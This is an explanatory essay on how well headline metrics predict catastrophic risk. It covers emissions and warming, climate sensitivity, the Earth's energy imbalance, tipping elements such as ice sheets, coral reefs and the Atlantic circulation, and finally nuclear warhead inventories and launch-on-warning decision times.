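The economic estimates are less reassuring than they look, because a projected loss of 15% gives little information about the chance of a much larger one. Burgess and colleagues accept that researchers should explore unlikely global catastrophes even within their preferred range of warming. Such work appears scarce. Kemp and colleagues cite a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, of which only 189 (9%) had a dedicated discussion of more extreme health effects or of systemic risks such as famine and conflict.

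## How far emissions determine future warming

The dispute over worst cases was partly about which emissions scenarios are plausible. Even if that question were settled, a wide range of temperatures would still be possible, because the warming caused by a tonne of carbon dioxide depends on several uncertain steps.

### From emissions to temperature

Land and oceans absorb about half of the carbon dioxide that people emit. *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, puts the land's share over the past decade at 22% and the oceans' at 27%. The rest stays in the air, where the concentration of carbon dioxide should reach 427.7 parts per million in 2026, 54% above the pre-industrial level.

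The share of carbon dioxide emissions that land and oceans absorb varies from year to year. One part per million in the atmosphere is about 7.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. At the average rate of uptake, the 43.3 billion tonnes emitted in 2026 would raise the concentration by about 2.8 parts per million, but the projected rise is 2.2. Uptake on land weakened sharply during the El Niño of 2023–24 and then recovered, and CSIRO expects the current El Niño to affect land uptake in 2027. The concentration could therefore rise faster that year even if emissions fall.

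Greenhouse gases warm the planet by making it harder for heat to escape to space. Scientists measure this effect as radiative forcing, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Forster and colleagues estimate that long-lived greenhouse gases now exert a forcing of 3.58 watts per square metre, including 2.37 from carbon dioxide. Aerosols, fine particles that come mainly from burning fuel and vegetation, offset about 0.96 watts by reflecting sunlight and brightening clouds. With smaller influences included, the total since 1750 is 3.10 watts.

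As the planet warms, it radiates more heat, which works against the forcing. The difference is the Earth's energy imbalance. Leaving out natural variability,

N = F + λΔT

where N is the imbalance, F is the forcing and ΔT is the warming so far. The feedback parameter λ (lambda) is a negative number that gives the extra energy the planet loses for each degree of warming. If the forcing stays constant, the surface keeps warming until N returns to zero.

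### Annual and cumulative emissions

Much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for centuries, so warming depends on the total emitted over time, not the amount in any one year. The IPCC estimates that each 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by 0.45 °C, with at least a two-in-three chance that the true figure is between 0.27 and 0.63 °C. Warming rises nearly linearly with total emissions because two effects roughly cancel. Each extra tonne traps less heat than the one before, but the land and oceans also absorb a smaller share of it.

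The best estimate is that emissions in 2026 add about 0.02 °C of warming. The 0.4% fall in fossil emissions avoided about 0.15 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 0.00007 °C of warming. Falling annual emissions slow the growth of the cumulative total, but carbon dioxide keeps adding to warming until net emissions reach about zero.

The same relationship lets scientists calculate a carbon budget, the amount that people can still emit before warming reaches a given limit. For 1.5 °C, Forster and colleagues start from average human-caused warming of 1.24 °C in 2016–2025 and allow 0.10 °C for future changes in other gases and aerosols:

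(1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10) ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 360 billion tonnes

They then subtract about 220 billion tonnes, nearly all of it emitted since the middle of that decade. Their published budget from the start of 2026 is 130 billion tonnes, or about three years of emissions. The same calculation gives about 370 billion tonnes with a response of 0.27 °C and about 30 billion with 0.63 °C. Depending on how far methane and other pollutants are cut, the budget could be another 200 billion tonnes higher or lower, a change larger than the published budget itself.

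Over longer periods, the range leads to large differences in temperature. The table starts from human-caused warming of 1.37 °C in 2025, adds the warming from carbon dioxide emitted from 2026 to 2100, and holds all other human influences at their present strength.

| Emissions from 2026 to 2100 | Total (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 at 0.27 °C | At 0.45 °C | At 0.63 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
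| Fall steadily to zero | 1,600 | 1.8 °C | 2.1 °C | 2.4 °C |
| Stay at the 2026 level | 3,250 | 2.2 °C | 2.8 °C | 3.4 °C |
| Rise steadily to double | 4,900 | 2.7 °C | 3.6 °C | 4.4 °C |

Even if emissions were certain to stay flat for the rest of the century, the likely range of warming would still be 2.2 to 3.4 °C, with up to a one-in-three chance of warming outside that range.

### Climate sensitivity and its upper end

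Much of this uncertainty comes from climate sensitivity. A doubling of carbon dioxide exerts a forcing of about 3.93 watts per square metre. Setting the imbalance to zero in the equation above gives

climate sensitivity = −3.93 ÷ λ

The IPCC's best estimate of the long-term warming from a doubling of atmospheric CO₂ is 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. The IPCC has high confidence in the lower end of the very likely range but only medium confidence in the upper end.

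One way scientists estimate climate sensitivity is to add up the feedbacks that strengthen or weaken warming, such as extra water vapour, melting ice and changes in clouds. Clouds are the largest source of uncertainty because they both reflect sunlight and trap heat, and small changes in their extent or height can shift the balance between the two. Scientists can also compare temperatures and greenhouse gas levels in past climates, such as the last ice age. Those reconstructions are imprecise, and feedbacks in a world with vast ice sheets may differ from those in a warmer one.

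The third method uses warming since the nineteenth century. A rough version combines that warming (1.37 °C), an imbalance of 1.12 watts (the average for 2013–2025) and the three values Forster and colleagues give for total forcing. The uncertainty in total forcing comes mostly from aerosols.

| Forcing (watts per square metre) | Feedback parameter λ | Implied climate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 3.83 (weak aerosol cooling) | −1.98 | 2.0 °C |
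| 3.10 (best estimate) | −1.45 | 2.7 °C |
| 2.35 (strong aerosol cooling) | −0.90 | 4.4 °C |

The low and high forcings are almost equally far from the best estimate, but the high forcing lowers the implied sensitivity by only 0.7 °C, while the low forcing raises it by 1.7 °C. Sensitivity has λ in its denominator, so when λ is near zero, a small error in it changes the sensitivity a lot. Strong aerosol cooling could have hidden much of the warming from greenhouse gases, so the modest warming observed so far doesn't rule out a high sensitivity.

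The historical record may also mislead because of where the ocean warmed. From 1980 to 2005 the eastern Pacific warmed slowly or even cooled, which favoured low clouds that reflect sunlight. If that pattern is temporary, past warming understates the long-run response. Researchers try to correct for this by running atmospheric models with the observed sea temperatures, but *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026) found a substantial bias in runs that leave out changes in greenhouse gases and aerosols.

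### Why the energy imbalance is growing

The Earth's energy imbalance averaged 0.40 watts per square metre in 1976–1995 and 1.04 in 2006–2025, according to Forster and colleagues. It reached a record 1.8 in 2023. In 2025, a team led by Thorsten Mauritsen of Stockholm University argued that the imbalance had grown to almost double what climate models predicted, according to Eos, a magazine of the American Geophysical Union. If the models are missing a feedback that strengthens warming, climate sensitivity could be higher than most scientists think.

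Cleaner air explains some of the rise. New fuel rules cut sulphur dioxide emissions from international shipping from 10.4 million tonnes in 2019 to 2.0 million in 2020. Forster and colleagues estimate that falling sulphur emissions from all sources added about 0.1 watts per square metre of forcing between 2020 and 2025. They also estimate that long-lived greenhouse gases alone had caused more than 1.6 °C of warming by 2025, though cooling from other pollution still offsets part of it. Greenhouse gas totals leave out this effect, so governments can speed up warming by cleaning the air without changing the headline figure.

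Clouds account for a larger part. Ceppi, Wilson Kemsley and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging low-cloud feedback and adjustment in global satellite observations*, found that the imbalance grew by 0.44 watts per decade from mid-2003 to mid-2024, and that a decline in low cloud supplied half of that, or 0.22 watts. They separated the causes of the decline using observed links between clouds and conditions such as surface temperature, humidity and wind. Warming itself accounted for 0.09 watts, the direct effect of greenhouse gases on clouds for 0.05, and aerosols for 0.03. Natural variability contributed 0.01 watts, give or take 0.08, and the rest was unexplained.

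Climate models produce low-cloud trends similar in size to the observed decline. Ceppi and colleagues therefore conclude that the decline isn't evidence of an unexpectedly strong cloud feedback, and that any general error in the models probably has another source. Their comparison used a limited set of models, several of them with high climate sensitivity, so it can't rule out a bias across models as a whole.

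A different method counts against low values of sensitivity. Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, found that the trend in the total imbalance does little to constrain sensitivity. They then split the imbalance into absorbed sunlight, which has risen strongly, and heat radiated to space, which has also risen and partly offsets the extra sunlight. Models with a sensitivity of 2.93 °C or less failed to match the satellite record of these two trends. For a model with a sensitivity of 2.5 °C to match the trend in sunlight, the warming effect of falling aerosol pollution would have to be at least 50% stronger than current estimates.

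*Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude* (Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen, 2026) compares satellite measurements of Earth's energy imbalance with 239 runs of 30 climate models. Every observed annual value, including the 2023 record, fell within the range of the runs. Models with sensitivities of 3 to 5 °C best matched the average imbalance since 2001, but only 10 of the 30 models had a trend consistent with the observations. Many models started too high and ended too low, so part of their agreement with the observed average comes from errors that cancel. Bimpiri and colleagues think natural variability or incorrect forcing in the models is a more likely explanation for this pattern than an underestimated sensitivity.

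This evidence is stronger against low sensitivities than in favour of very high ones, but it still affects the probability of very high ones. Suppose the IPCC's best estimate of 3 °C is the median, and there is a one-in-six chance of a sensitivity above 4 °C. If new evidence excluded everything below about 2.9 °C and left the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged, the chance of exceeding 4 °C would roughly double, to one in three. Model comparisons over 25 years are too weak to exclude that whole range, but the example shows how evidence against low sensitivities can raise the risk without any new evidence for high ones.

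### Energy imbalance and ocean heat as early signals

The oceans take up most of the surplus energy, so their heat content is close to a running total of the imbalance. Ocean heat content is steadier than surface temperature, which fluctuates as heat moves between the surface and deeper water. The imbalance should also respond to emission cuts sooner than temperature does. Bimpiri and colleagues find that in scenarios that keep warming below 2 °C, the imbalance peaks in the 2030s, several decades before temperature stabilises. However, the more recent *Constraints on climate change stabilization based on observations of Earth's energy imbalance* finds that the imbalance is very unlikely to start falling before the early 2040s, even with low emissions.

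How much future warming a given imbalance leads to depends on future emissions and the strength of climate feedbacks. If forcing stayed constant, the surface would have to warm by N ÷ |λ| to eliminate the imbalance. For an imbalance of 1.12 watts per square metre, that is another 0.6, 0.8 or 1.2 °C under the three feedback values in the table above. If carbon dioxide emissions stopped, the oceans would keep absorbing carbon as well as heat, and the falling atmospheric concentration would offset much of that warming.

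Satellites measure changes in Earth's energy imbalance much better than its level. Their raw readings are wrong by several watts per square metre, which is more than the imbalance itself. Scientists correct them to match the ocean's heat gain between 2005 and 2015, so satellites don't provide an independent check on the level. Estimates of the change also differ, although their error margins overlap. Satellites show an increase of 0.44 watts per square metre per decade since 2001, while ocean data show 0.30. The ocean estimate also assumes that water below 2,000 metres heats at a constant rate.

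Short-term changes in the imbalance need to be interpreted with caution, because natural variability can shift it by as much as 0.2 watts even over 15 years. Loeb (2026) reported in *Earth's Energy Imbalance* that the recent surge had subsided appreciably because the planet was radiating much more heat to space. Bimpiri and colleagues tested whether the average imbalance in 2001–2012 could predict warming over the next 12 years. The trend line across all the model runs predicted the warming correctly, but among individual runs with a realistic imbalance, one cooled and another warmed more than twice as fast as the real world.

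Energy imbalance is therefore a useful early check on whether the planet is responding as expected, but a poor predictor of the next decade's temperature. *Earth's Energy Imbalance More Than Doubled in Recent Decades* (2025) warns that the ability to measure it is deteriorating rapidly as agencies retire satellites.

### Physics and future emissions in the tail

For the three emissions paths above, uncertainty about emissions and uncertainty about the physical response are similar in size. With flat emissions, the likely range of physical responses spans 1.2 °C of warming. With the central response, the lowest and highest paths differ by 1.5 °C. The 1.5 °C figure depends on the choice of paths, and nobody has a reliable way to assign probabilities to decades of energy policy.

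The chance of extreme warming depends heavily on emissions. Suppose the warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 follows a normal distribution, with a two-thirds chance of being between 0.27 and 0.63 °C. The chance of exceeding 4 °C in 2100 is then about 3% if emissions stay flat, about 30% if they steadily double, and close to zero if they fall steadily to zero. For a given total of CO2 emissions, all of the remaining risk comes from the climate's physical response and other pollutants. These percentages are probably too low for the worst cases, because a normal distribution gives little probability to extreme values and the calculation leaves out most of the carbon that tipping elements could release.

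Annual emissions are a poor guide to this risk because one year's level is weak evidence of future emissions. Mongabay's *Record fossil fuel emissions in 2025 despite renewables buildout, report says* (2025) reports that the world was heading for 4 °C of warming by 2100 before the Paris Agreement of 2015, compared with a later projection of 2.6 °C. Yet annual carbon dioxide emissions rose by 1.2% over the decade after the agreement and never fell below their 2015 level for long. Projected warming fell because emissions growth had slowed from 18.4% in the previous decade and analysts came to expect much lower emissions in the future.

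## How far global temperature determines tipping risk

Even a perfect forecast of global temperature would leave much of the damage uncertain. Some harms grow steadily with warming, but certain large parts of the climate system, called tipping elements, can shift into a different state once they pass a tipping point, a threshold beyond which the change sustains itself. Global temperature is a good guide to tipping risk only if the thresholds depend mainly on temperature and scientists know roughly where they lie. Both conditions hold better for ice sheets than for the Amazon rainforest or Atlantic currents.

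### How change becomes self-sustaining

The surface of the Greenland ice sheet is cold partly because it is high. Air is about 6 °C warmer for every kilometre of descent. When melting lowers the surface, the ice is exposed to warmer air and melts faster, which lowers the surface further.

Whether this process runs away depends on its strength. Suppose warming lowers the surface by 1 metre, and each metre of lowering leads to a further *g* metres through extra melting. The total is

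1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = 1/(1 − *g*)

as long as *g* is below 1. If *g* is 0.5, the surface sinks by 2 metres and then stops. If *g* is 0.9, it sinks by 10 metres. Once *g* reaches 1, each round of melting is at least as large as the last, and the ice keeps shrinking even if the climate gets no warmer. The tipping point is the amount of warming at which this happens.

Many feedbacks never get strong enough to sustain a change after warming stops. For example, when Arctic summer sea ice melts, it exposes dark water that absorbs more sunlight and causes more melting, but the exposed ocean also loses more heat. Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (2022), removed summer sea ice from the list of tipping elements because its loss would probably not continue if warming stopped.

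Tipping is also hard to reverse. The central estimate is that Greenland's ice sheet can survive up to about 1.5 °C of warming. Once lost, it would have to regrow from low, warm ground, and evidence from models and past climates suggests it would reach full size only below about 0.5 °C of warming.

### What temperature captures

Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated thresholds for 16 tipping elements from climate records, observations and models. Abrams, Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2025) updated several of these estimates in *Earth System Tipping Points and Risks*, part of the Global Tipping Points Report 2025. The table combines both sources and includes the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth, and convection in the Labrador and Irminger Seas near Greenland, where some of that water sinks.

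| Tipping element | Central threshold (°C) | Range (°C) | Years to complete (range) | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.2 | 1.0–1.5 | 10 | Loss of marine habitat and livelihoods |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 | 0.8–3.4 | 10,000 (1,000–15,000) | Seas about 7 m higher |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 | 1.0–3.0 | 2,000 (500–13,000) | Seas 3–5 m higher |
| Abrupt permafrost thaw | 1.5 | 1.0–2.3 | 200 (100–300) | About 50% more carbon released than by gradual thaw |
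| Labrador and Irminger Sea convection | 1.8 | 1.1–3.8 | 10 (5–50) | About 3 °C of regional cooling |
| Mountain glaciers | 2.0 | 1.5–3.0 | 200 (50–1,000) | Loss of meltwater |
| East Antarctic basins below sea level | 3.0 | 2.0–6.0 | 2,000 (500–10,000) | Further rise in sea level |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 | 1.5–6.0 | 100 (50–200) | 0.1–0.2 °C of extra global warming |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0 | 1.4–8.0 | 50 (15–300) | 4–10 °C of regional cooling, weaker monsoons |
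| Permafrost collapse | 4.0 | 3.0–6.0 | 50 (10–300) | 0.2–0.4 °C of extra global warming |

The 2022 estimates were 1.5 °C for coral reefs, at most 3.0 °C for Greenland and at least 2.0 °C for the Amazon. For West Antarctica, Abrams and colleagues kept the range but suggested a precautionary limit of 0.5 °C, which is well below today's warming.

Armstrong McKay and colleagues call tipping "possible" above the bottom of a range and "likely" above the central estimate. A simple assumption shows how the risk might grow in between. Suppose the central estimate is the most probable threshold, and the probability falls in a straight line to zero at each end of the range. The chance that a given level of lasting warming is above the threshold is then:

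| Tipping element | 1.4 °C | 1.5 °C | 2.0 °C | 2.8 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 20% | 27% | 60% | 93% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 16% | 25% | 67% | 99% |
| Amazon rainforest | 0% | 0% | 3% | 19% |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 0% | Under 1% | 2% | 11% |

These numbers are illustrative, since the ends of the ranges are expert judgements, not hard limits. But they show why a tenth of a degree matters, as going from 1.4 to 1.5 °C adds 7 percentage points to the risk for Greenland and 9 for West Antarctica. The last column is the warming that the UN Environment Programme expects by 2100 under current policies.

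Temperature is a useful guide to tipping risk partly because nothing better is available. Abrams and colleagues think precise probabilities for tipping are often misleading or impossible to determine. Their prototype risk register, a table for ranking dangers, therefore sorts tipping points by the temperature at which they become a concern.

### What temperature leaves out

Some thresholds are so uncertain that knowing the global temperature barely narrows the estimate of tipping risk. The threshold range for the Atlantic circulation covers almost every level of warming considered plausible. More research has not always reduced the uncertainty. A 2008 assessment put the thresholds for both the Atlantic circulation and West Antarctica at 3.5 to 5.5 °C. By 2022, the Atlantic range had more than doubled in width, and the West Antarctic range was entirely below 3.5 °C.

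Tipping risk also depends on how long warming stays above a threshold. Armstrong McKay and colleagues think the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets might survive if warming exceeded 1.5 °C and then fell back, probably within decades. If Greenland's ice took 10,000 years to melt at a steady pace, 50 years above its threshold would remove only 0.5% of it, raising sea level by 3.5 centimetres. Convection in the Labrador Sea, however, could shut down completely within 50 years.

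Past climates suggest that the duration of warming matters. Greenland seems to have lost more ice in a warm period about 400,000 years ago than in one about 125,000 years ago. The older period may have been slightly warmer, but Abrams and colleagues attribute the larger loss mainly to the period's greater length. November 2026 was the first month on record more than 2 °C above pre-industrial levels, according to *Collapse of a Key Ocean Current System Could Be Locked In* (Drugmand, 2026). One month at that temperature is too short to commit an ice sheet to collapse, but an ocean heatwave of similar length can kill coral.

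Tipping risk can also depend on how fast temperature rises. In rate-induced tipping, conditions change faster than a system can adjust, and it tips before reaching the threshold that would apply under slow change. The Atlantic circulation may behave this way. *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (SciTechDaily, 2026), a Utrecht University account, describes research suggesting that the circulation has no fixed breaking temperature and that its survival could depend on how fast the planet warms. If so, reaching 2 °C in 50 years would carry a different risk from reaching it in 200.

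In the Amazon, tipping risk depends on deforestation as well as global temperature. Trees return moisture to the air, and this moisture supplies about a third of the basin's rain, so clearing forest in one place can dry out forest elsewhere. Abrams and colleagues describe modelling by Wunderling and colleagues that puts the threshold for regional dieback at 3.7 to 4.0 °C of warming without deforestation. If people cleared 22 to 28% of the forest, the threshold would fall to between 1.5 and 1.9 °C. About 17% of the forest has been lost since the 1970s.

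If Wunderling and colleagues are right, clearing roughly a tenth more of the forest could move it as far toward dieback as 2 °C of warming would, while barely changing global temperature. In a different model, which simulates individual storms, rainfall was less sensitive to deforestation, although the simulation was short.

The Atlantic circulation depends on salty water, which is dense enough to sink when it cools in the far north. The sinking helps draw more salty water northwards. Rain and melting ice dilute the surface water and make it less likely to sink. A weaker flow brings less salt, which weakens the flow further. In 2023, convection in the Labrador Sea reached less than 700 metres deep after extreme melting of Arctic sea ice had freshened the surface. Many climate models leave out meltwater from Greenland, which Armstrong McKay and colleagues consider one reason the models may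 overstate the circulation's stability.

Tipping elements also affect each other. Abrams and colleagues assessed 20 such interactions and judged that 15 make tipping more likely, four make it less likely and one could do either. Nine involve the Atlantic circulation. For example, meltwater from Greenland weakens the circulation, but a weaker circulation cools Greenland and slows the melting. Overall, interactions probably lower the thresholds in the table, which were estimated for each element separately. But the interactions take time, and Abrams and colleagues think the direct effect of warming matters more.

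A system can pass its tipping point long before anyone sees the consequences. Greenland lost about 196 cubic kilometres of ice a year between 2010 and 2022, enough to raise the sea by roughly half a millimetre a year. At that pace the ice sheet would last about 14,000 years. No one can tell from this rate alone whether the sheet has passed its threshold, because an irreversible collapse could at first look much like a reversible retreat.

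The delay could be long in the ocean too. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), an experiment in writing climate assessments with AI, cites simulations by Kim and colleagues in which the Atlantic circulation collapsed as much as 1,300 years after crossing its threshold. For tipping elements this slow to respond, temperature is more valuable as an early signal of danger, and the absence of visible collapse is weak evidence of safety.

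### The coral reef dispute

Coral reefs are the best available test of these thresholds, because their threshold is low and they respond within about a decade. Corals get much of their food from algae that live inside them. In a marine heatwave they expel the algae and turn white, which is called bleaching, and they often die if the heat lasts. Seaweed can then take over the reef and stop new coral from settling. The reef has then tipped locally, because cooler water may no longer bring the coral back.

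Abrams and colleagues conclude that warming has passed 1.2 °C, the central estimate of the threshold for widespread reef loss. Every common measure of current warming is above that level, including the ten-year average of 1.26 °C and the human-caused warming of 1.37 °C in 2025. But both figures are still within the threshold's estimated range of 1.0 to 1.5 °C. Under the straight-line assumption used above, the chance that reefs have passed their threshold is about 62% using the ten-year average and 89% using human-caused warming, so the result depends partly on the choice of temperature measure.

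The strongest evidence that coral reefs have passed their tipping point is the global bleaching event that began in 2023. By April 2025 it had exposed 84% of the world's coral reef area to heat severe enough to cause bleaching, compared with 66% in the previous global event, from 2014 to 2017. It also killed types of coral that scientists had thought were resilient.

Other researchers suspect that forecasts of coral loss are too pessimistic. A review by Klein and colleagues (2024) found that scientists disproportionately cite methods that predict greater damage, often simple models in which coral dies once accumulated heat passes a fixed limit. Most of the projections they reviewed gave no probabilities. In laboratory tests, Jury and Toonen (2024) found that many Indo-Pacific corals pass on enough of their heat tolerance for populations to adapt to the warming allowed by the Paris Agreement,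 though not to much more. Abrams and colleagues reply that nobody has confirmed this on real reefs, which also suffer from pollution and overfishing.

Newer data give some support to both sides. The Global Coral Reef Monitoring Network analysed more than 21 million observations from about 37,000 sites and found that hard coral cover had fallen 9.5% below its historical average, according to The News International's *Coral reefs facing 'irreversible decline' as global recovery windows collapse, study warns* (2026). Lyne (2026), in *Coral recovery time cut short by warming oceans*, reports that damaging events now strike before recovering corals can mature and reproduce. A separate assessment by the International Union for Conservation of Nature put 96% of the world's major shallow reefs at risk of collapse within about 50 years, according to Tomassoni (2026), in *Most of the World's Shallow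 Coral Reefs Could Collapse*.

A coral loss of about 10% over four decades is far from the near-total die-off that the word "tipping" suggests. The IPCC expects losses of 70 to 90% at 1.5 °C of warming. If the threshold is 1.2 °C and the transition takes about ten years, monitoring should show much larger losses by the mid-2030s. If it doesn't, the estimated threshold is probably too low or the estimated timescale too short.

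The evidence on recovery also raises doubts about whether the global decline is self-sustaining. Tomassoni's *Coral Reefs Can Recover But Relentless Marine Heat Waves Won't Let Them* (2026) describes reefs that could regrow if they had more time between heatwaves. That suggests repeated heat is causing much of the damage, with seaweed preventing recovery on some reefs. Whether the decline is self-sustaining or driven by repeated heat would matter if the oceans cooled, but either explanation implies further decline while they keep warming.

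### Early warnings for the Atlantic circulation

Because temperature is a poor guide to the risk of the Atlantic circulation tipping, researchers have looked for signs of instability in the circulation itself. They usually look for critical slowing down, the tendency of a system near a tipping point to recover more slowly from small disturbances.

A simple model shows what to look for. Suppose that each year's departure from normal is a fraction *a* of the previous year's, plus a random shock with variance σ². The correlation between one year and the next, called autocorrelation, is then *a*, and the variance of the whole series is

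σ² ÷ (1 − *a*²)

When the system recovers quickly, with *a* at 0.5, the variance is 1.3σ². It rises to 5.3σ² when *a* is 0.9 and to 50σ² when *a* is 0.99. When *a* reaches 1, the system no longer recovers. Rising variance and rising autocorrelation together therefore suggest that a system is losing stability.

Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen of the University of Copenhagen used both statistics in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023). Continuous measurements across the Atlantic began only in 2004, so they used sea surface temperatures near Greenland since 1870 as a stand-in for the strength of the circulation. They found that both had risen. By extending the trend, they estimated that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095.

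Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) replied that the uncertainties are too large to predict when the circulation will tip. The calculation assumes that the circulation approaches its threshold in a simple and steady way, and that temperature in one patch of ocean represents the whole system. The early records have many gaps, and improvements in ships and instruments could have changed the statistics without any change in the ocean. When the critics varied these choices, the estimated dates ranged from 2050 to 8065.

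This criticism discredits the date but doesn't settle whether the circulation is losing stability. Later results conflict. Terhaar and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the circulation from the heat passing between ocean and air, and found no weakening over the past 60 years. Other reconstructions show a decline of about 15% over 50 years. Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) found in a simplified model that warnings based only on statistics can be false alarms.

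A physics-based indicator, the strength of the salt feedback, gives more cause for concern. Van Westen and colleagues (2024) measured it, and their results suggest that the Atlantic overturning circulation has become less stable over the past 40 years. Climate models are biased on this indicator, which could make them underestimate the risk. Baker and colleagues (2025), however, found that winds over the Southern Ocean kept some circulation going in the models even under extreme warming. Critics note that these simulations were fairly short and that the weak flow resembles what remains after a collapse in longer ones.

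The circulation may also collapse in stages. In *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, Lohmann (2025) built a simple model in which water stops sinking in one region before another. Different measurements gave different warning trends, making it hard to tell whether a partial or a full collapse was coming, or when. Rapid change also makes warnings less reliable. In *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026), the standard statistics gave false alarms for simulated circulations that later recovered, because variance rose in those runs as well.

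None of these measures is ready to replace temperature as a guide for policy. They are stronger evidence that the risk deserves attention than of how high it is. The IPCC has also raised its assessment of the risk. Armstrong McKay and colleagues note that it rated a collapse this century "very unlikely" in 2019 and "unlikely" in 2021.

### From tipping point to human catastrophe

A tipping point is a physical event, and many would not come close to killing or ruining a large share of humanity. To qualify for the 2022 list, a regional element only had to affect about 100 million people or have great value as a unique feature of the Earth. Losing coral reefs would be a disaster for marine life and for many of the hundreds of millions of people the reefs support, but most of humanity would survive.

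If the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the East Antarctic basins, the mountain glaciers, the permafrost and 40% of the Amazon all tipped, the 2022 estimates imply about 0.6 to 0.8 °C of extra warming in total, some of it spread over millennia. This does not suggest runaway warming. A collapse of the Atlantic circulation would lower the global average by about 0.5 °C, so the headline metric would improve while conditions in Europe and the monsoon regions got much worse.

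Any catastrophe would therefore have to come through rising seas, failed harvests or the political effects of both. For ice sheets, the speed of collapse matters most. If Greenland's ice raised the sea by 7 metres, the rise would average 7 centimetres a century over 10,000 years, but 70 centimetres a century over 1,000. West Antarctica's ice sheet could collapse faster. In one set of models, Antarctic ice loss under high emissions raised the sea by as much as 4.4 metres by 2300. Coastal cities would face enormous losses, although people would have generations to move.

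The Atlantic circulation is a stronger candidate for a global catastrophe because it could collapse within decades and disrupt food production on several continents at once. In climate models where a collapse can occur, yearly rainfall drops by 29% in the West African monsoon and 19% in the Indian summer monsoon. More than a billion people live in those regions. Drugmand reports that Iceland already treats the risk as a national security threat.

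The link from lost rainfall to mass death is much less certain. It depends on food reserves, trade and cooperation between governments, which climate models don't include. The Global Tipping Points Report 2023 found little empirical evidence of cascades in which one tipping point sets off another, and even less evidence on how physical changes lead to social collapse.

History is only a partial guide to the harm a tipping point could cause. Evidence from clam and mussel shells suggests that ocean convection near Greenland passed a tipping point in the fourteenth century, as Europe entered the Little Ice Age. Humanity survived, but that shift was smaller than a full collapse of the Atlantic circulation. The last full collapses happened more than 6,000 years ago, before there were large states or a global food trade to disrupt.

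## Warhead totals and the chance of nuclear war

Governments control the number of nuclear warheads they keep more directly than they control global temperature. But the chance of nuclear war also depends on how many of those warheads they mount on missiles, how fast they could fire them, and how leaders would respond to a warning of attack. Barrett noted in *False Alarms, True Dangers* that war between the United States and Russia could still begin by mistake, even though shrinking arsenals can make it seem remote.

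### What the total includes

The total inventory of 12,187 warheads combines weapons in very different states of readiness. The table uses estimates by Kristensen and Korda.

| Category | January 2026 | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Total inventory | 12,187 | −54 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 2,442 | −185 |
| Military stockpile | 9,745 | +131 |
| Deployed (part of the stockpile) | 4,012 | +100 |
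| On high operational alert (part of those deployed) | 2,100–2,200 | — |

Deployed warheads are mounted on missiles or kept at bases with operational forces. Those on high operational alert are mounted on missiles that can be launched within minutes, and nearly all of these warheads are American or Russian.

The total fell because the United States and Russia dismantled retired warheads faster than the world's usable stockpile grew. Dismantling these weapons makes them harder to steal or bring back into service, but it has little effect on the chance of war, since no military planned to fire them.

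Russia accounts for 91 of the 131 usable warheads added in the latest year, mostly because Kristensen and Korda reassessed its shorter-range weapons. China added about 20, and India and North Korea about 10 each. The longer trend is clearer, as usable warheads have increased for nine years in a row from a low of 9,272 in 2017, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

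The world had more than 70,000 warheads at the peak in the mid-1980s (L'Orient Today, 2026). Today's total is about 17% of that, but there is no evidence that the chance of nuclear war has fallen in proportion. The number of warheads on alert hasn't fallen recently. *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen and McKinzie, 2012) estimated that four countries had about 1,940 warheads ready for use at short notice, slightly fewer than the current estimate.

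### From detection to a president's decision

The United States and Russia say they keep missiles on alert so that an enemy can't destroy them in their silos. A single missile with several warheads can hit several silos, so a government that waits for the explosions could lose much of its land-based force. Launch on warning avoids that loss, but leaders have to decide before they can be certain an attack is real.

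*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) describes how the US handles a warning of missile attack. A sensor, usually a satellite that detects hot exhaust, picks up a possible launch. Officers at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian warning command, then hold a Missile Display Conference to check the signal. If a second type of sensor, usually a ground radar, also indicates an attack, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If NORAD has high confidence in the warning, a Missile Attack Conference brings in the president, who must decide whether to fire.

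The timeline below is for a missile that takes 30 minutes to arrive. The first two times are US estimates of what China's new warning satellites can do, and the rest are illustrative.

| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | A satellite detects the missile |
| 3–4 | The warning reaches a command centre |
| 12 | Radars confirm the attack |
| 15 | Officers brief the president |
| 25 | Last chance to order a launch before impact |
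| 30 | The missile arrives |

In this example the president has ten minutes to decide. If a submarine close to the coast fired a missile that arrived in ten minutes, the last chance to respond would come at minute 5, before radar confirmation or a briefing. Barrett and colleagues estimate that the available decision time ranges from half an hour, in an optimistic case, to effectively zero.

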